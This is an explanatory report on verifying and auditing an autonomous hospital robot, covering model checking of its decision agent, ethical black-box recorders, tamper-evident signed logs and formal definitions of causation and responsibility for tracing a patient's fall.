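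The checks exposed errors that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the agent had no plan for what to do if it learned of a newly broken thruster after aborting a manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The developers added plans for both. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mention another error found this way, in which a satellite that was ordered to move elsewhere while dealing with a broken fuel line could try to go to two places at once.

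The checks were slow even though these programs are small. Running time depends on both the number of states and the amount of logical reasoning each state requires, which varies greatly. The developers also had to restrict the fourth property to a single thruster because the version with all three was too large to construct in a reasonable time. Computers have become faster since 2013, but each additional yes-or-no report still doubles the number of combinations. The hospital robot's agent should therefore receive few reports, and engineers should check its classes of decision separately where they can.

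### What the proof leaves open

The ward property guarantees only that the robot believes it has access whenever it enters, not that anyone granted access. If the programmer had put the timeout error in the door module, so that it reported "granted" whenever a request timed out, the robot would still have driven into the isolation ward and the property would still have held. Similarly, an agent may slow down for everyone it believes to be in its path and still hit a patient the trained detector missed.

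Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit because nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what an action will lead to. They compare the agent to a person, whom we regard as acting safely if she considers all the information she has and competently makes the safest choice she can. They aim to prove that the agent never intends anything it believes will end badly. If the agent causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, they call the agent "innocent".

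Distinguishing the agent's rules from its beliefs helps an investigator find who is accountable. If the agent obeyed its rules but acted on a false belief, the investigator should turn to the owner of the module that produced the belief. If the belief was true, the rule itself may be at fault, and the owner of the procedure must explain it. The proof excludes a third possibility, that the software broke its own rule.

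The ward property would also hold for a robot that never entered any ward. Engineers should therefore prove a second property as well, for example that the robot eventually enters a ward once it believes it has access. The hospital's head of security must confirm that the formulas express her access policy, but she probably does not read temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the properties into natural language for people in her position.

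### Reactions, rules and principles

Different parts of the robot need different kinds of evidence. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* divides an autonomous system into three layers for this purpose. The reactions layer contains low-level control, the rules layer contains explicit requirements, such as those from regulations, and the principles layer contains more abstract priorities for situations the rules do not settle.

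| Layer | Hospital robot | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Slows down when a wheel slips | Mathematical analysis of the controller, simulation and physical tests |
| Rules | Enters a ward only with access | Model checking of the agent against the formal rule |
| Principles | Puts people's escape from a fire before its delivery | Model checking of the priorities, and human review of whether they are right |

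The principles layer is the hardest to certify. Suppose the robot's rules require it to stop and call for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation, and never to block a fire door. If it meets an unfamiliar situation in a fire doorway, it cannot obey both rules. A model checker can verify that the agent always follows a given order of priority, but not that the order is right. Existing standards are of little help, because most contain little or no guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. Somebody at the hospital must approve the order of priority, so the order needs its own row in the register.

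Attempting a proof can reveal such conflicts early. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that verifying an aircraft's agent against the Rules of the Air can expose inconsistencies in the rules.

### Between the checked program and the moving robot

A proof can leave out much of a robot's software. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) left a nuclear inspection robot's ordinary navigation software unverified and added a small safety agent whose only plan is to stop the robot if an obstacle is too close. The original requirement was for the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

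AJPF cannot express explicit time limits, so the proved property uses "eventually" instead of "immediately". If the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. A robot that took ten minutes to stop would satisfy this property. So would a robot with failed brakes, because the plan adds the belief "stopped" right after it sends the stop command.

In the code that Benjumea and colleagues print, the random generator can supply the report "stopped" but never "too close". If nothing else in the test setup supplied "too close", the agent never believed it was too close, and the property held trivially. An auditor should ask to see at least one run in which the dangerous condition occurs.

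They also had to show that the safety agent could overrule the navigation software. A small Python program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. When the agent requests a stop, the program replaces every speed command with zero. Otherwise, it passes commands on unchanged. They rewrote the program's core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which proved that the Dafny version behaves this way. The robot runs the Python version, so the proof applies to the robot only if the logic of the two versions matches.

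Several other parts had no proof, including the operating system, the software that carries messages between modules and the code that processes sensor data. The 5 cm threshold was in separate Java code, so a misplaced decimal point there would not have affected the proof about the agent. Although the design requires the navigation software and the safety agent to be independent, they shared a computer and a laser sensor, and a fault in that sensor could have disabled both.

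Timing requires a different tool. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), which studied convoys of self-driving vehicles, used AJPF to verify the agents' decisions and Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, to verify their timing. The hospital robot would need a tool like Uppaal to check its 60-second wait behind a trolley and the closing time of the physiotherapy corridor.

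### Checking the proof against simulation and physical tests

Model checking covers every run of a simplified system. A simulator can run the robot's real code with more realistic physics, but only for a sample of cases. Physical tests are the most realistic, but they are slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers can do only a few.

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, combined three methods to check a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot must let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. They built a probabilistic model by hand, simulated the robot's real code with a virtual person, and ran experiments with the physical robot. When the results differed, they looked for an error in the models or in how they had expressed the requirements, corrected it and repeated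 the checks until the results agreed.

Agreement between the three methods makes an error in any one model less likely, but it does not help much if all three rely on the same misunderstanding. For example, if nobody at the manufacturer has thought about crutches, then crutches will be missing from the model, the simulator and the test corridor.

Even crude simulation is useful. Luckcuck cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation. This result does not show how many bugs the field test missed. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris, where physical tests exposed hardware limits on requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

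Tests can also show how often something happens, which AJPF cannot calculate because it does not support probabilities. In simulation, the nuclear robot's safety agent had to stop the robot so often that Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software. They then moved cones and barrels into the physical robot's path, and it stopped every time. They warn that stopping is not always safe, since the robot might stop near a hazard.

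Tests are most useful to the hospital for checking the assumptions behind the proof. If the proof assumes that messages from the door system always arrive, testers should interrupt the network while the robot is waiting. If the proof assumes that the agent learns when someone withdraws access, testers should withdraw access just as the robot starts to move.

### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

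Until recently, few manufacturers could afford to verify much more than a small agent. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), verified software is rare mainly because people have to write the proofs by hand.

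AI suits the task of writing these proofs because a separate program checks each one. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes do little harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The Russian-language news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that automated testing with unusual inputs had missed.

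These proofs concern compiled code, which is much closer to what a machine executes than the Dafny copy of the nuclear robot's Python program. They still depend on a model of the processor and operating system, and they cover 239 specified entry points for inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that programs do not crash, but not that a robot will avoid entering the wrong ward.

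The cost of proof is now low enough to estimate in computing fees. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on one AI prover's average of $12.60 per problem. The estimate is rough because that average comes from other kinds of problems and the prover solved only 54% of a mathematics benchmark. Costs are also falling. A newer system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) chooses which goals to work on and how much to spend on each, and it cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest alternative. A hospital robot's decision agent would probably have far fewer goals than an operating system kernel such as seL4.

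AI can prove that programs do what their designers intended, as well as that they don't crash. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step method that produced proofs for more than thirty algorithms with the coding tool Claude Code. The complete program had to pass Dafny's verifier in its standard configuration, even if its parts had been proved separately. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), earlier models invented supporting theorems and left gaps in proofs, so the researchers wrote the core of the proof themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 later added further parts, including theorems that the program's final result is correct. Human reviewers still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

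This check is now the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the nuclear robot case supports their point. The weakness there was in the property and its surroundings, and a longer proof would not have helped.

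AI-written proofs could also create a new problem for attribution. If an AI system writes the ward rule, the formula and the proof, the checker may accept the proof even though no person has decided that the formula expresses the access policy. The register should therefore record who approved each property, its wording in natural language and the assumptions behind it.

Each proof applies to only one version of the software. If the manufacturer changes even one plan, it has to run the checks again, which is more practical when the proofs take less computation. The hospital also needs a reliable record that the version on the robot is the one that passed.

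## Keeping a record of decisions that can be trusted

To explain the patient's fall, the hospital must show what information the decision agent held when it chose the detour and which version was running. This requires a record made at the moment of the decision. The record must also withstand challenges from people who would gain by disputing it, such as the manufacturer's insurer.

### One complete entry

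An entry should let a stranger find the right row of the decision register, the person who answered for it that day and the facts on which the robot acted. This invented entry for the detour would be enough:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | Robot 2, entry 48,213, 9 March 2027, 13:42:07 |
| Decision | Register row 1: take a detour, wait or turn back |
| Inputs | Laser scanner: main corridor blocked for 60 seconds (entry 48,198). Map: physiotherapy corridor open to robots until 14:00. Delivery due on Ward 6 at 13:50 |
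| Options | Detour, arriving at 13:47. Wait, arrival time unknown. Turn back, delivery missed |
| Choice and reason | Detour. Plan 7: usual corridor blocked, permitted detour available, arrival before the deadline |
| Versions | Decision agent 4.2, person detector 3.8, map 31 |
| Authority | Detour procedure, version 5, valid until 30 June 2027. Approver: chief operating officer. Owner: head of logistics |
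| Human intervention | None. Supervisor 07 on duty, no alert sent |
| Intended effect | Robot in the physiotherapy corridor by 13:44 |
| Protection | Hash of entry 48,212, signature of robot 2's decision agent |

The entry lists the robot's options because the patient may reasonably ask why the robot did not just wait. The agent, the map and the procedure have separate version numbers because different people approve them. If nobody intervened, the human intervention field must contain "None", since a blank could also mean that the field had failed. The agent should write the entry before it moves, so that nobody can word the reason to fit the outcome.

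Because a missed detection triggers no decision, the robot also needs a continuous recording of what its sensors and detector produced.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed such a recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They modelled it on the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958 and which now captures more than 1,000 parameters. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research into what the box should record, how often and for how long, and how it should protect privacy.

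Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, answered part of this with a draft open standard, which anyone may implement without a fee. The box receives data from the robot and sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. It holds three types of record:

- A single "meta data" record gives the robot's name, its manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person. The robot's version number, serial number and operator are optional.
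- A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- The remaining "robot data" records hold motor commands and positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound, camera images, users' commands and the robot's decisions. Each must include the time and a checksum, but all the operational data are optional.

The draft format records each decision as a four-digit code, which the manufacturer or operator defines, and a reason in words, which may be blank. In the draft's example, a robot records a left turn with the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". The format has no standard fields for the options, software version or authority behind each decision, although manufacturers can add their own. It also allows only one responsible person for the whole robot and keeps no history of who held that role. The hospital would have to link each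 decision code to a row of its register.

By default, the box samples motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and the camera every ten seconds or less often. It records commands as they occur. A robot moving at one metre per second travels at least ten metres between images, so a patient could step out of a doorway and fall without appearing in any image. The hospital should ask for a much higher rate, at least for the half-minute before any contact.

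When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. This suits a machine that runs for years, but somebody has to copy the data soon after an accident, or the robot will overwrite it as it keeps running. The checksum reveals only accidental damage, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. It also would not catch a wrong entry. In the sample log in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022), a "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command eight records earlier, presumably because of a copying error. Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

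### What logs and witnesses contributed to mock investigations

The same research project, RoboTIPS, tested black boxes by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and investigators who did not know the plot inspected the scene, questioned everyone and read the log.

The first case involved a care robot that failed to raise the alarm when an elderly resident fell. The team ran a pilot in April 2022 and a full version that July, and both times the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role. Winfield describes the pilot's witnesses as "not always reliable", but he held back the detailed findings so that the team could reuse the plot.

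The earlier paper *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how an investigation of this story might go. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's communication hub, that its camera data were faulty and that it asked aloud for help, but contains nothing about the fall. The resident explains that she had climbed on a chair, and a cleaner mentions wiping the robot with disinfectant. The disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, none of which would have recorded the cause.

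In June 2023 the team investigated a toy robot dog after a virus had changed its behaviour. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators found the cause by combining testimony with the log. The team did not act out the harm itself, a girl's distress.

The most informative case was a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps a worker lift boxes. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how "Paul" got into a scuffle with his supervisor, "Mike", while wearing the exoskeleton, and Mike fell. Paul went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face. The recorder was designed to store twelve values a second, including signals from sensors on Paul's arm muscles, but because of a fault that day it recorded no muscle data.

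| Question | Log | Witnesses | Investigators' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement by the exoskeleton at the time, but no muscle data | Mike said yes, Paul said no | Low |
| Why did Paul have the second accident? | Every value fell to zero, which indicated a loss of power | Paul had ignored advice to take a break and had not waited for a new supervisor | High |

The investigators needed the witnesses to learn that Paul broke the company's safety rules, and the log to establish the power failure. The row of zeros in the log could also have meant that the recorder had failed. The investigators' conclusion was right, since the organisers had cut the power on purpose, but the team recommended adding a regular "heartbeat" record to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators also wished they had read the log before the interviews so that they could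 have asked better questions. They warned that reading it first is also risky, because a log is persuasive but incomplete.

These exercises show that investigators can use witness accounts to correct a log, and vice versa. They do not measure how much the log helped, because nobody investigated the same accidents without one. Nobody had a motive to alter the data, either. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) calls black-box data "another form of witness testimony", which is a good way to treat a log that one of the parties may have supplied.

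### Whether the logged reason was the real one

"Obstacle detected" does not explain much. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, presents TRACE, a framework that logs each step from sensor data to action in four layers:

- Perception: every detected object, with a confidence score and the sensor data behind it.
- Belief: what the robot infers, such as "aisle blocked", with links to the observations that support it.
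- Action: the command, the alternatives, the reason, and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen differently.
- Execution: the difference between what the robot intended and what it did.

In one example, a robot stops for a worker. The logged reason is that the worker is 1.5 metres away with a collision risk of 0.70. The entry also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

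Temel tested TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot that made ten decisions a second. The test covered five scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing or a forklift on a collision course, with 100 decisions in each. The simulation included deliberate faults. For example, the camera was unavailable 12% of the time, and the software cut off 2% of the logged reasons and left 2.5% of the lists of alternative conditions unfinished.

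| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Factors in a decision with a documented link to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | Time without gaps in the record | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | Decisions whose action, alternatives and reason are all in the log | 98.1% |

These results largely reflect the fault rates that Temel chose. The last result also conflicts with the paper's count of 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would give 95.4%. That lower figure fits the simulation better, because the cut-off reasons and unfinished lists alone would make about 22 records incomplete. Each decision is supposed to score yes or no, so a scenario of 100 decisions should score a whole percentage, but one scored 96.6%. The published figure may therefore include partial credit. Temel estimated the scores of rival methods without running them,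 and no physical robot has used the framework.

Even a score of 100% would not show that the logged reason was the real one, because it measures only whether the log contains a reason. Suppose the robot's route planner chooses the physiotherapy corridor because its scoring formula favours short trips, and a separate module then logs the reason as "main corridor blocked". The entry is true, but the robot would have gone the same way if the main corridor had been clear.

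An investigator can test for this by replaying the decision. She runs the same version of the software on the logged inputs and checks that it chooses the detour again. Then she changes "blocked" to "clear" and reruns it. If the software still chooses the detour, the decision did not depend on the logged reason. Each of TRACE's alternative conditions is a prediction that she can test in the same way, although Temel's evaluation checked only whether the conditions were in the log.

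Recording the reason for a decision is easier for the hospital robot's decision agent, because the code that executes a plan can also log which plan it was. The detector has no plans, so its log entry can contain the image, the software version and the output "no person", but no reason that anyone could check against a rule.

### Making alterations visible

Replay proves nothing if someone has edited the inputs. The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. In practice nobody can find different data that give the same string. *Traceable World State* (2026) describes a robot log in which each record contains the hash of the one before:

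`hᵢ = SHA-256(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)`

Here `v` is the version of the record format, `i` the record's number, `hᵢ₋₁` the previous record's hash and `u` the new data. If someone changes the detour record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. The reading program checks the whole chain before it releases any data and reports the first line that fails.

Anyone who controls the whole file can defeat this by changing an entry and recalculating every later hash, or by deleting entries from the end. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly notes that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects cloud logs but requires users to trust Amazon. That kind of trust is misplaced when whoever runs the log is a party to the dispute, as the robot's manufacturer would be after the fall.

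Digital signatures prevent the manufacturer from forging messages from the hospital's door system. The door system signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. However, the manufacturer could still rewrite and re-sign messages from its own detector.

The parties need to commit to the log's contents before anyone knows there will be a dispute. A Merkle tree lets them do this with little computation. The recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root, so if the hospital, the manufacturer and the insurer each receive the root every minute, none of them can later rewrite an entry without contradicting the others' copies. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, so the hospital can show the patient's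 lawyer the entry about the robot's detour without revealing the rest.

### Audita's record and its assumptions

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine these techniques in a record for groups of robots, software agents and human supervisors. Each message has five parts:

- its author
- its content
- the hashes of the messages it acts on, which Du and Chen call citations
- the effect that the author intends
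- the author's signature over all of this

The recipient signs a receipt. At the end of each fixed period, or epoch, the recorder signs the Merkle root of that period's messages, links it to the previous root and publishes it. When several companies are involved, they can all sign the root.

For the detour, the decision agent's message would cite the laser scanner's report and the message that put the detour procedure into force, so the investigator doesn't have to guess which of thousands of earlier messages mattered. The system rejects any command that cites nothing. The intended effect, "in the physiotherapy corridor by 13:44", lets her check whether the command was carried out before she treats it as part of the cause.

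Du and Chen's guarantees depend on assumptions that the hospital would have to examine one by one.

Replay requires the software to give exactly the same result when someone runs it again, so model versions and random numbers must be fixed. Running two replays at once can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, which can change the result. If the robot relies on an outside AI service whose model version and random numbers its owner cannot fix, replay gives only statistical support. The hospital's decision agent should meet the requirement for exact replay, but questions about how the patient would have moved need a simulation.

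The record must include all influence between the parties. If the head of logistics telephones the remote support team and asks for faster deliveries, the call will not appear in the record, and anyone relying on it may wrongly clear her of responsibility. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring staff to also enter any such request in the system before it takes effect.

**Key custody.** A signature reliably identifies the sender only if nobody has stolen the signing key. Messages remain attributable even when the rightful keyholder misbehaves, because her signature still identifies her.

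Messages are protected from deletion only once the recorder seals their epoch, so whoever controls the recorder can drop them before then. Short epochs reduce this risk, but a robot that loses its network connection in the basement may carry unsealed messages for several minutes.

### When someone destroys evidence

If the manufacturer deletes the detector's "no person" message after the fall, the message's hash remains in the sealed root's records and in every message that cited it. The message's identifier also includes the name of its author, the detector. Verification sorts messages into those that pass every check, those that fail a check and those that are missing, so the auditor can see that a message from the detector is missing.

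Du and Chen prove that this gap cannot clear anyone of responsibility unnoticed. Their method gives each party a degree of responsibility, based on whether the harm would have happened without its messages. When messages are missing, the method calculates the result for every combination of present and absent messages that fits the surviving evidence, and reports a range. Deleting messages can lower the bottom of that range, but can never push the top below the degree that the full record would give. The report also identifies the parties whose messages are missing.

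Uncertainty about a missing message can still hurt people who deleted nothing. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident. If someone deletes one, the record no longer rules out that the other was the only cause, so the upper end of the range of possible responsibility rises for the remaining command's author. The purchase contract should therefore state the consequences of a gap in the record. For example, it could require the party with custody of the missing message to explain why it is missing, and to bear the cost if it cannot.

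### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone used a certain key to sign a message and that the message has not changed since, but not that the message is true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes this point about Secure ROS 2, the security system for a widely used robotics platform. The system protects messages from tampering in transit but cannot establish that the data match the robot's physical state. When the detector missed the patient, its incorrect "no person" message would still have carried a valid signature.

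A cryptographic key also does not identify the person using it. If a nurse lends her badge to a colleague, the log will record the colleague's actions under the nurse's name, and the cryptography will not reveal the error. A receipt from the supervisor's console proves that an alert reached the console, not that she saw it, and the head of logistics can sign a detour procedure without understanding it. The hospital has to check for these failures by other means, such as timed trials of alerts and the interviews that test each owner's knowledge.

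Like any stated reason, a citation is only its author's claim about why it acted, and Du and Chen show how an insider could exploit this. A malicious module could wait for an innocent party's message, such as one from a nurse opening a door, and only then issue a harmful command that cites it. The harm would not have happened without the nurse, and every message would be genuine. No improvement to the log could prevent this attack, so Du and Chen also require a breach of duty before their system finds anyone culpable.

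### Storage, privacy and surveillance

Storage is the smallest of the costs for a hospital. Du and Chen measured 393 bytes for a signed message and 118 kilobytes for a complete incident. Temel estimates that logging ten full decisions a second takes far more, 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. That is at most about 1.5 terabytes per robot per year, and a hospital with three robots can easily afford to store it.

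A company with 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes to keep records for six months. Temel therefore suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions the system has flagged, with summaries of the rest. This is risky for attribution because a missed detection may raise no flag, and a patient who reports an injury two days later would then find only a summary. It would be safer to keep every entry in the decision register for the whole retention period and save space on raw sensor data.

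Privacy is a bigger concern. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020), Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues expected a home care robot's log to include video, voice recordings and data on the user's position and condition. In a hospital corridor, the same equipment would record patients who never agreed to it, and the recordings may reveal which clinic they attend.

A log that nobody can alter also makes it hard to delete personal data. Du and Chen solve this by sealing only the hashes and storing the content separately in encrypted form. To delete the content, the hospital destroys the decryption key, and the seal remains valid. The hospital has to encrypt the content before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise hash every possible badge number until one matched. The deletion also needs its own log entry citing the procedure that allowed it, or the deletion will look like destruction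 of evidence.

The record can become a way to monitor staff, because it shows how quickly each nurse opens a door and how long the supervisor takes to answer an alert on every shift. Winfield and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries usually keep safety data away from line managers and disciplinary procedures so that staff will speak openly. In aviation, no one is allowed to use what investigators collect after a major accident to punish individuals or pursue legal claims.

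The hospital cannot just copy that rule, because it keeps the log partly to find out who is accountable. It can keep interviews with the safety team and restrict the log, for instance by replacing badge numbers with codes. The head of security and a staff representative would each hold half of the key that links codes to names. They would use it only after an incident, and the log would record each use. Without some such protection, staff have good reason to lend each other badges or prop doors open, which would make the log least reliable for the people monitored most closely.

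## Tracing a harmful outcome back to those responsible

A trustworthy record shows that the decision agent chose the detour, that a nurse opened a door and that the detector reported no person. An investigator still has to work out which of these led to the patient's fall and who should be held accountable. Two shortcuts work for simple accidents but fail for slightly more complicated ones. The first is to blame whoever acted last before the harm. The second, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is to remove one action at a time and ask whether the harm would still have happened.

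### Where the shortcuts fail

Suppose the robot is stopped in a corridor and a porter kneels in front of it to pick up a box. The decision agent commands the robot to continue its delivery. The remote supervisor, whose camera does not show the floor, commands it to move to a safe position further along. Either command alone would start the wheels, and the robot rolls over the porter's hand.

If the agent's and supervisor's commands arrive together, their order in the log is arbitrary, so it is pointless to ask which came last. The but-for test doesn't help either. Each command would have moved the robot without the other, so neither passes the test and the injury seems to have no cause.

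Now suppose the supervisor pressed her button just after the agent acted, but a network delay held up her command until two seconds after the injury. Pressing the button was the last action before the harm, yet it contributed nothing. The but-for test also gives the wrong result. Without the agent's command, the supervisor's command would have moved the robot two seconds later and injured the porter anyway, because he was still kneeling there. Under the test, the agent's command therefore doesn't count as a cause, even though it was the one that injured him.

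The supervisor may also have sent no command. Suppose her instructions required her to stop the robot when it alerted her to an obstacle, and she did not. The agent's command is then the last action and the only one whose removal would have prevented the injury. An investigator who only tests the effect of removing log entries will overlook the supervisor, because the log has no entry for her failure to stop the robot.

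### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation meant to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The investigator first describes the accident with variables and equations. For the delayed command, these could be:

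```
agent_hits      = agent_sends
supervisor_hits = supervisor_sends and not agent_hits
injury          = agent_hits or supervisor_hits
```

A fact, or a combination of facts, is an *actual cause* of the injury if it meets three conditions:

- The fact and the injury both happened.
- If the fact had been different, the injury would not have happened, provided that the investigator may hold some other variables at the values they really had.
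- No smaller part of the combination would do.

Allowing the investigator to hold variables fixed improves on the but-for test. In the accident, the supervisor's command did not hit the porter, so the investigator may keep `supervisor_hits` false. If she then removes the agent's command, nothing hits him, which makes the agent's command a cause. The supervisor's command is not a cause, because whatever she holds fixed, removing it still leaves the agent's command to injure the porter. Halpern illustrates the same structure with two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later.

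When both commands arrive together, changing only one does not prevent the injury, because the other was really sent and the investigator may not assume otherwise. Changing both does prevent it, so the pair is the cause and each command is *part of a cause*. If the robot had needed both commands to start, each would have been a cause by itself. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition do not distinguish these situations, because they allow the investigator to assume that the other command was never sent.

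A missing stop needs its own variable, so that the injury depends on both the agent's command and the absence of a stop, and both count as causes. But by the same reasoning, a surgeon who walked past without pressing the emergency button also contributed to the injury. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) repaired an earlier version of the definition by adding a theory of what normally happens. A hospital can more simply include a missing action only if the decision register gave somebody a duty to take it.

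Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. Which commands count as causes also depends on the model's variables. If the model separately records whether the agent's command alone, the supervisor's alone or both together started the wheels, each command becomes a cause in its own right, because without it the robot would have started in a different way. A manufacturer and a hospital in dispute could therefore each choose the model that suits them. They should agree on the main variables before the robot enters service, or let an independent investigator choose them.

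### Degree of responsibility

The definition says whether something is a cause, but not how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a *degree of responsibility*:

`degree = 1 / (k + 1)`

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every winning vote is decisive and has degree 1.

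In the case of the porter's injury, where both commands arrived together, the agent's command becomes decisive if the supervisor's is removed. This takes one change, so *k* is 1 and its degree is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. By the same reasoning, the supervisor's command also has degree one half.

The measure also gives a sensible result for the three obstacle detectors that all wrongly voted "clear". Although no supplier was counterfactually responsible, each detector's vote has a degree of responsibility of one half, because if one detector had voted "blocked", each of the other two votes would have been decisive.

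These degrees need not add up to 1, so an insurer cannot use them as percentages to split a bill. If the robot had needed both commands to start, each command would have a degree of 1, for a total of 2. The degrees also shrink as the group grows. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter has a degree of only 1/501, so a company could look less responsible simply because more of its components made the same mistake.

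Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which also depends on what a person knew. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired them has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible.

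Suppose the head of logistics believed that one detour in a thousand would meet a patient whom the detector missed, and that her approval would be decisive in each of those cases. Her degree of blame for a fall would be 0.001, or 0.02 if she had known the true figure was one in fifty. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have known than about what she did know, so the manufacturer's duty to report weaknesses matters a great deal. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, but accept that moral judgements need both.

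### From commands to a verdict

In Audita, Du and Chen combine these ideas with their signed record. Someone first states the harm as a condition a program can check, such as "the robot touches a person". The program collects every verified message that leads to the harm through a chain of citations, and adds a variable for each required action that nobody took. It then works through four steps.

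1. *Discard.* If a command's intended effect never arrived, or did not contribute to the harm, the program drops the command. The supervisor's delayed command would go at this point.
2. *Grade.* The program searches the remaining messages for the smallest combinations that count as causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. A combination's grade is 1 divided by the number of facts in it plus the number of facts held fixed. Each party receives the highest grade of any combination that includes one of its messages.
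3. *Replay.* The program reruns the incident without the supposed cause. If the risk of harm does not fall by an agreed margin, it does not report that cause.
4. *Report.* For each party, the program reports separately which duties applied, whether the party broke one, how far it was a cause, and how bad the harm was. These are the four elements of negligence in law.

The order of the steps affects the grades. Chockler and Halpern give the child whose rock broke the bottle a degree of one half, because the other rock was on its way. Audita discards the overtaken command before grading, so the command that caused the damage gets a 1. That seems better for an accident investigation, since a late command from the supervisor does not make the agent's command any less harmful.

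The report on the patient's fall might look like this. The duties come from the decision register, but the facts about who fulfilled them are invented.

| Party | Duty in force | Breach | Degree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who opened the door | None concerning the route | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| Head of logistics | Review the map with each department every three months | Yes, last review five months ago | 1 | Culpable |
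| Manufacturer's safety director | Test with people on crutches and report weaknesses | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| Remote supervisor | Answer alerts within 20 seconds | No, the robot sent no alert | 0 | Not involved |

On causation alone, the nurse is as responsible as anyone, because the robot could not have reached the patient if she had kept the door shut. However, the duty column clears her. Audita also marks parties that pass on a command unchanged, since every link in such a chain can have degree 1.

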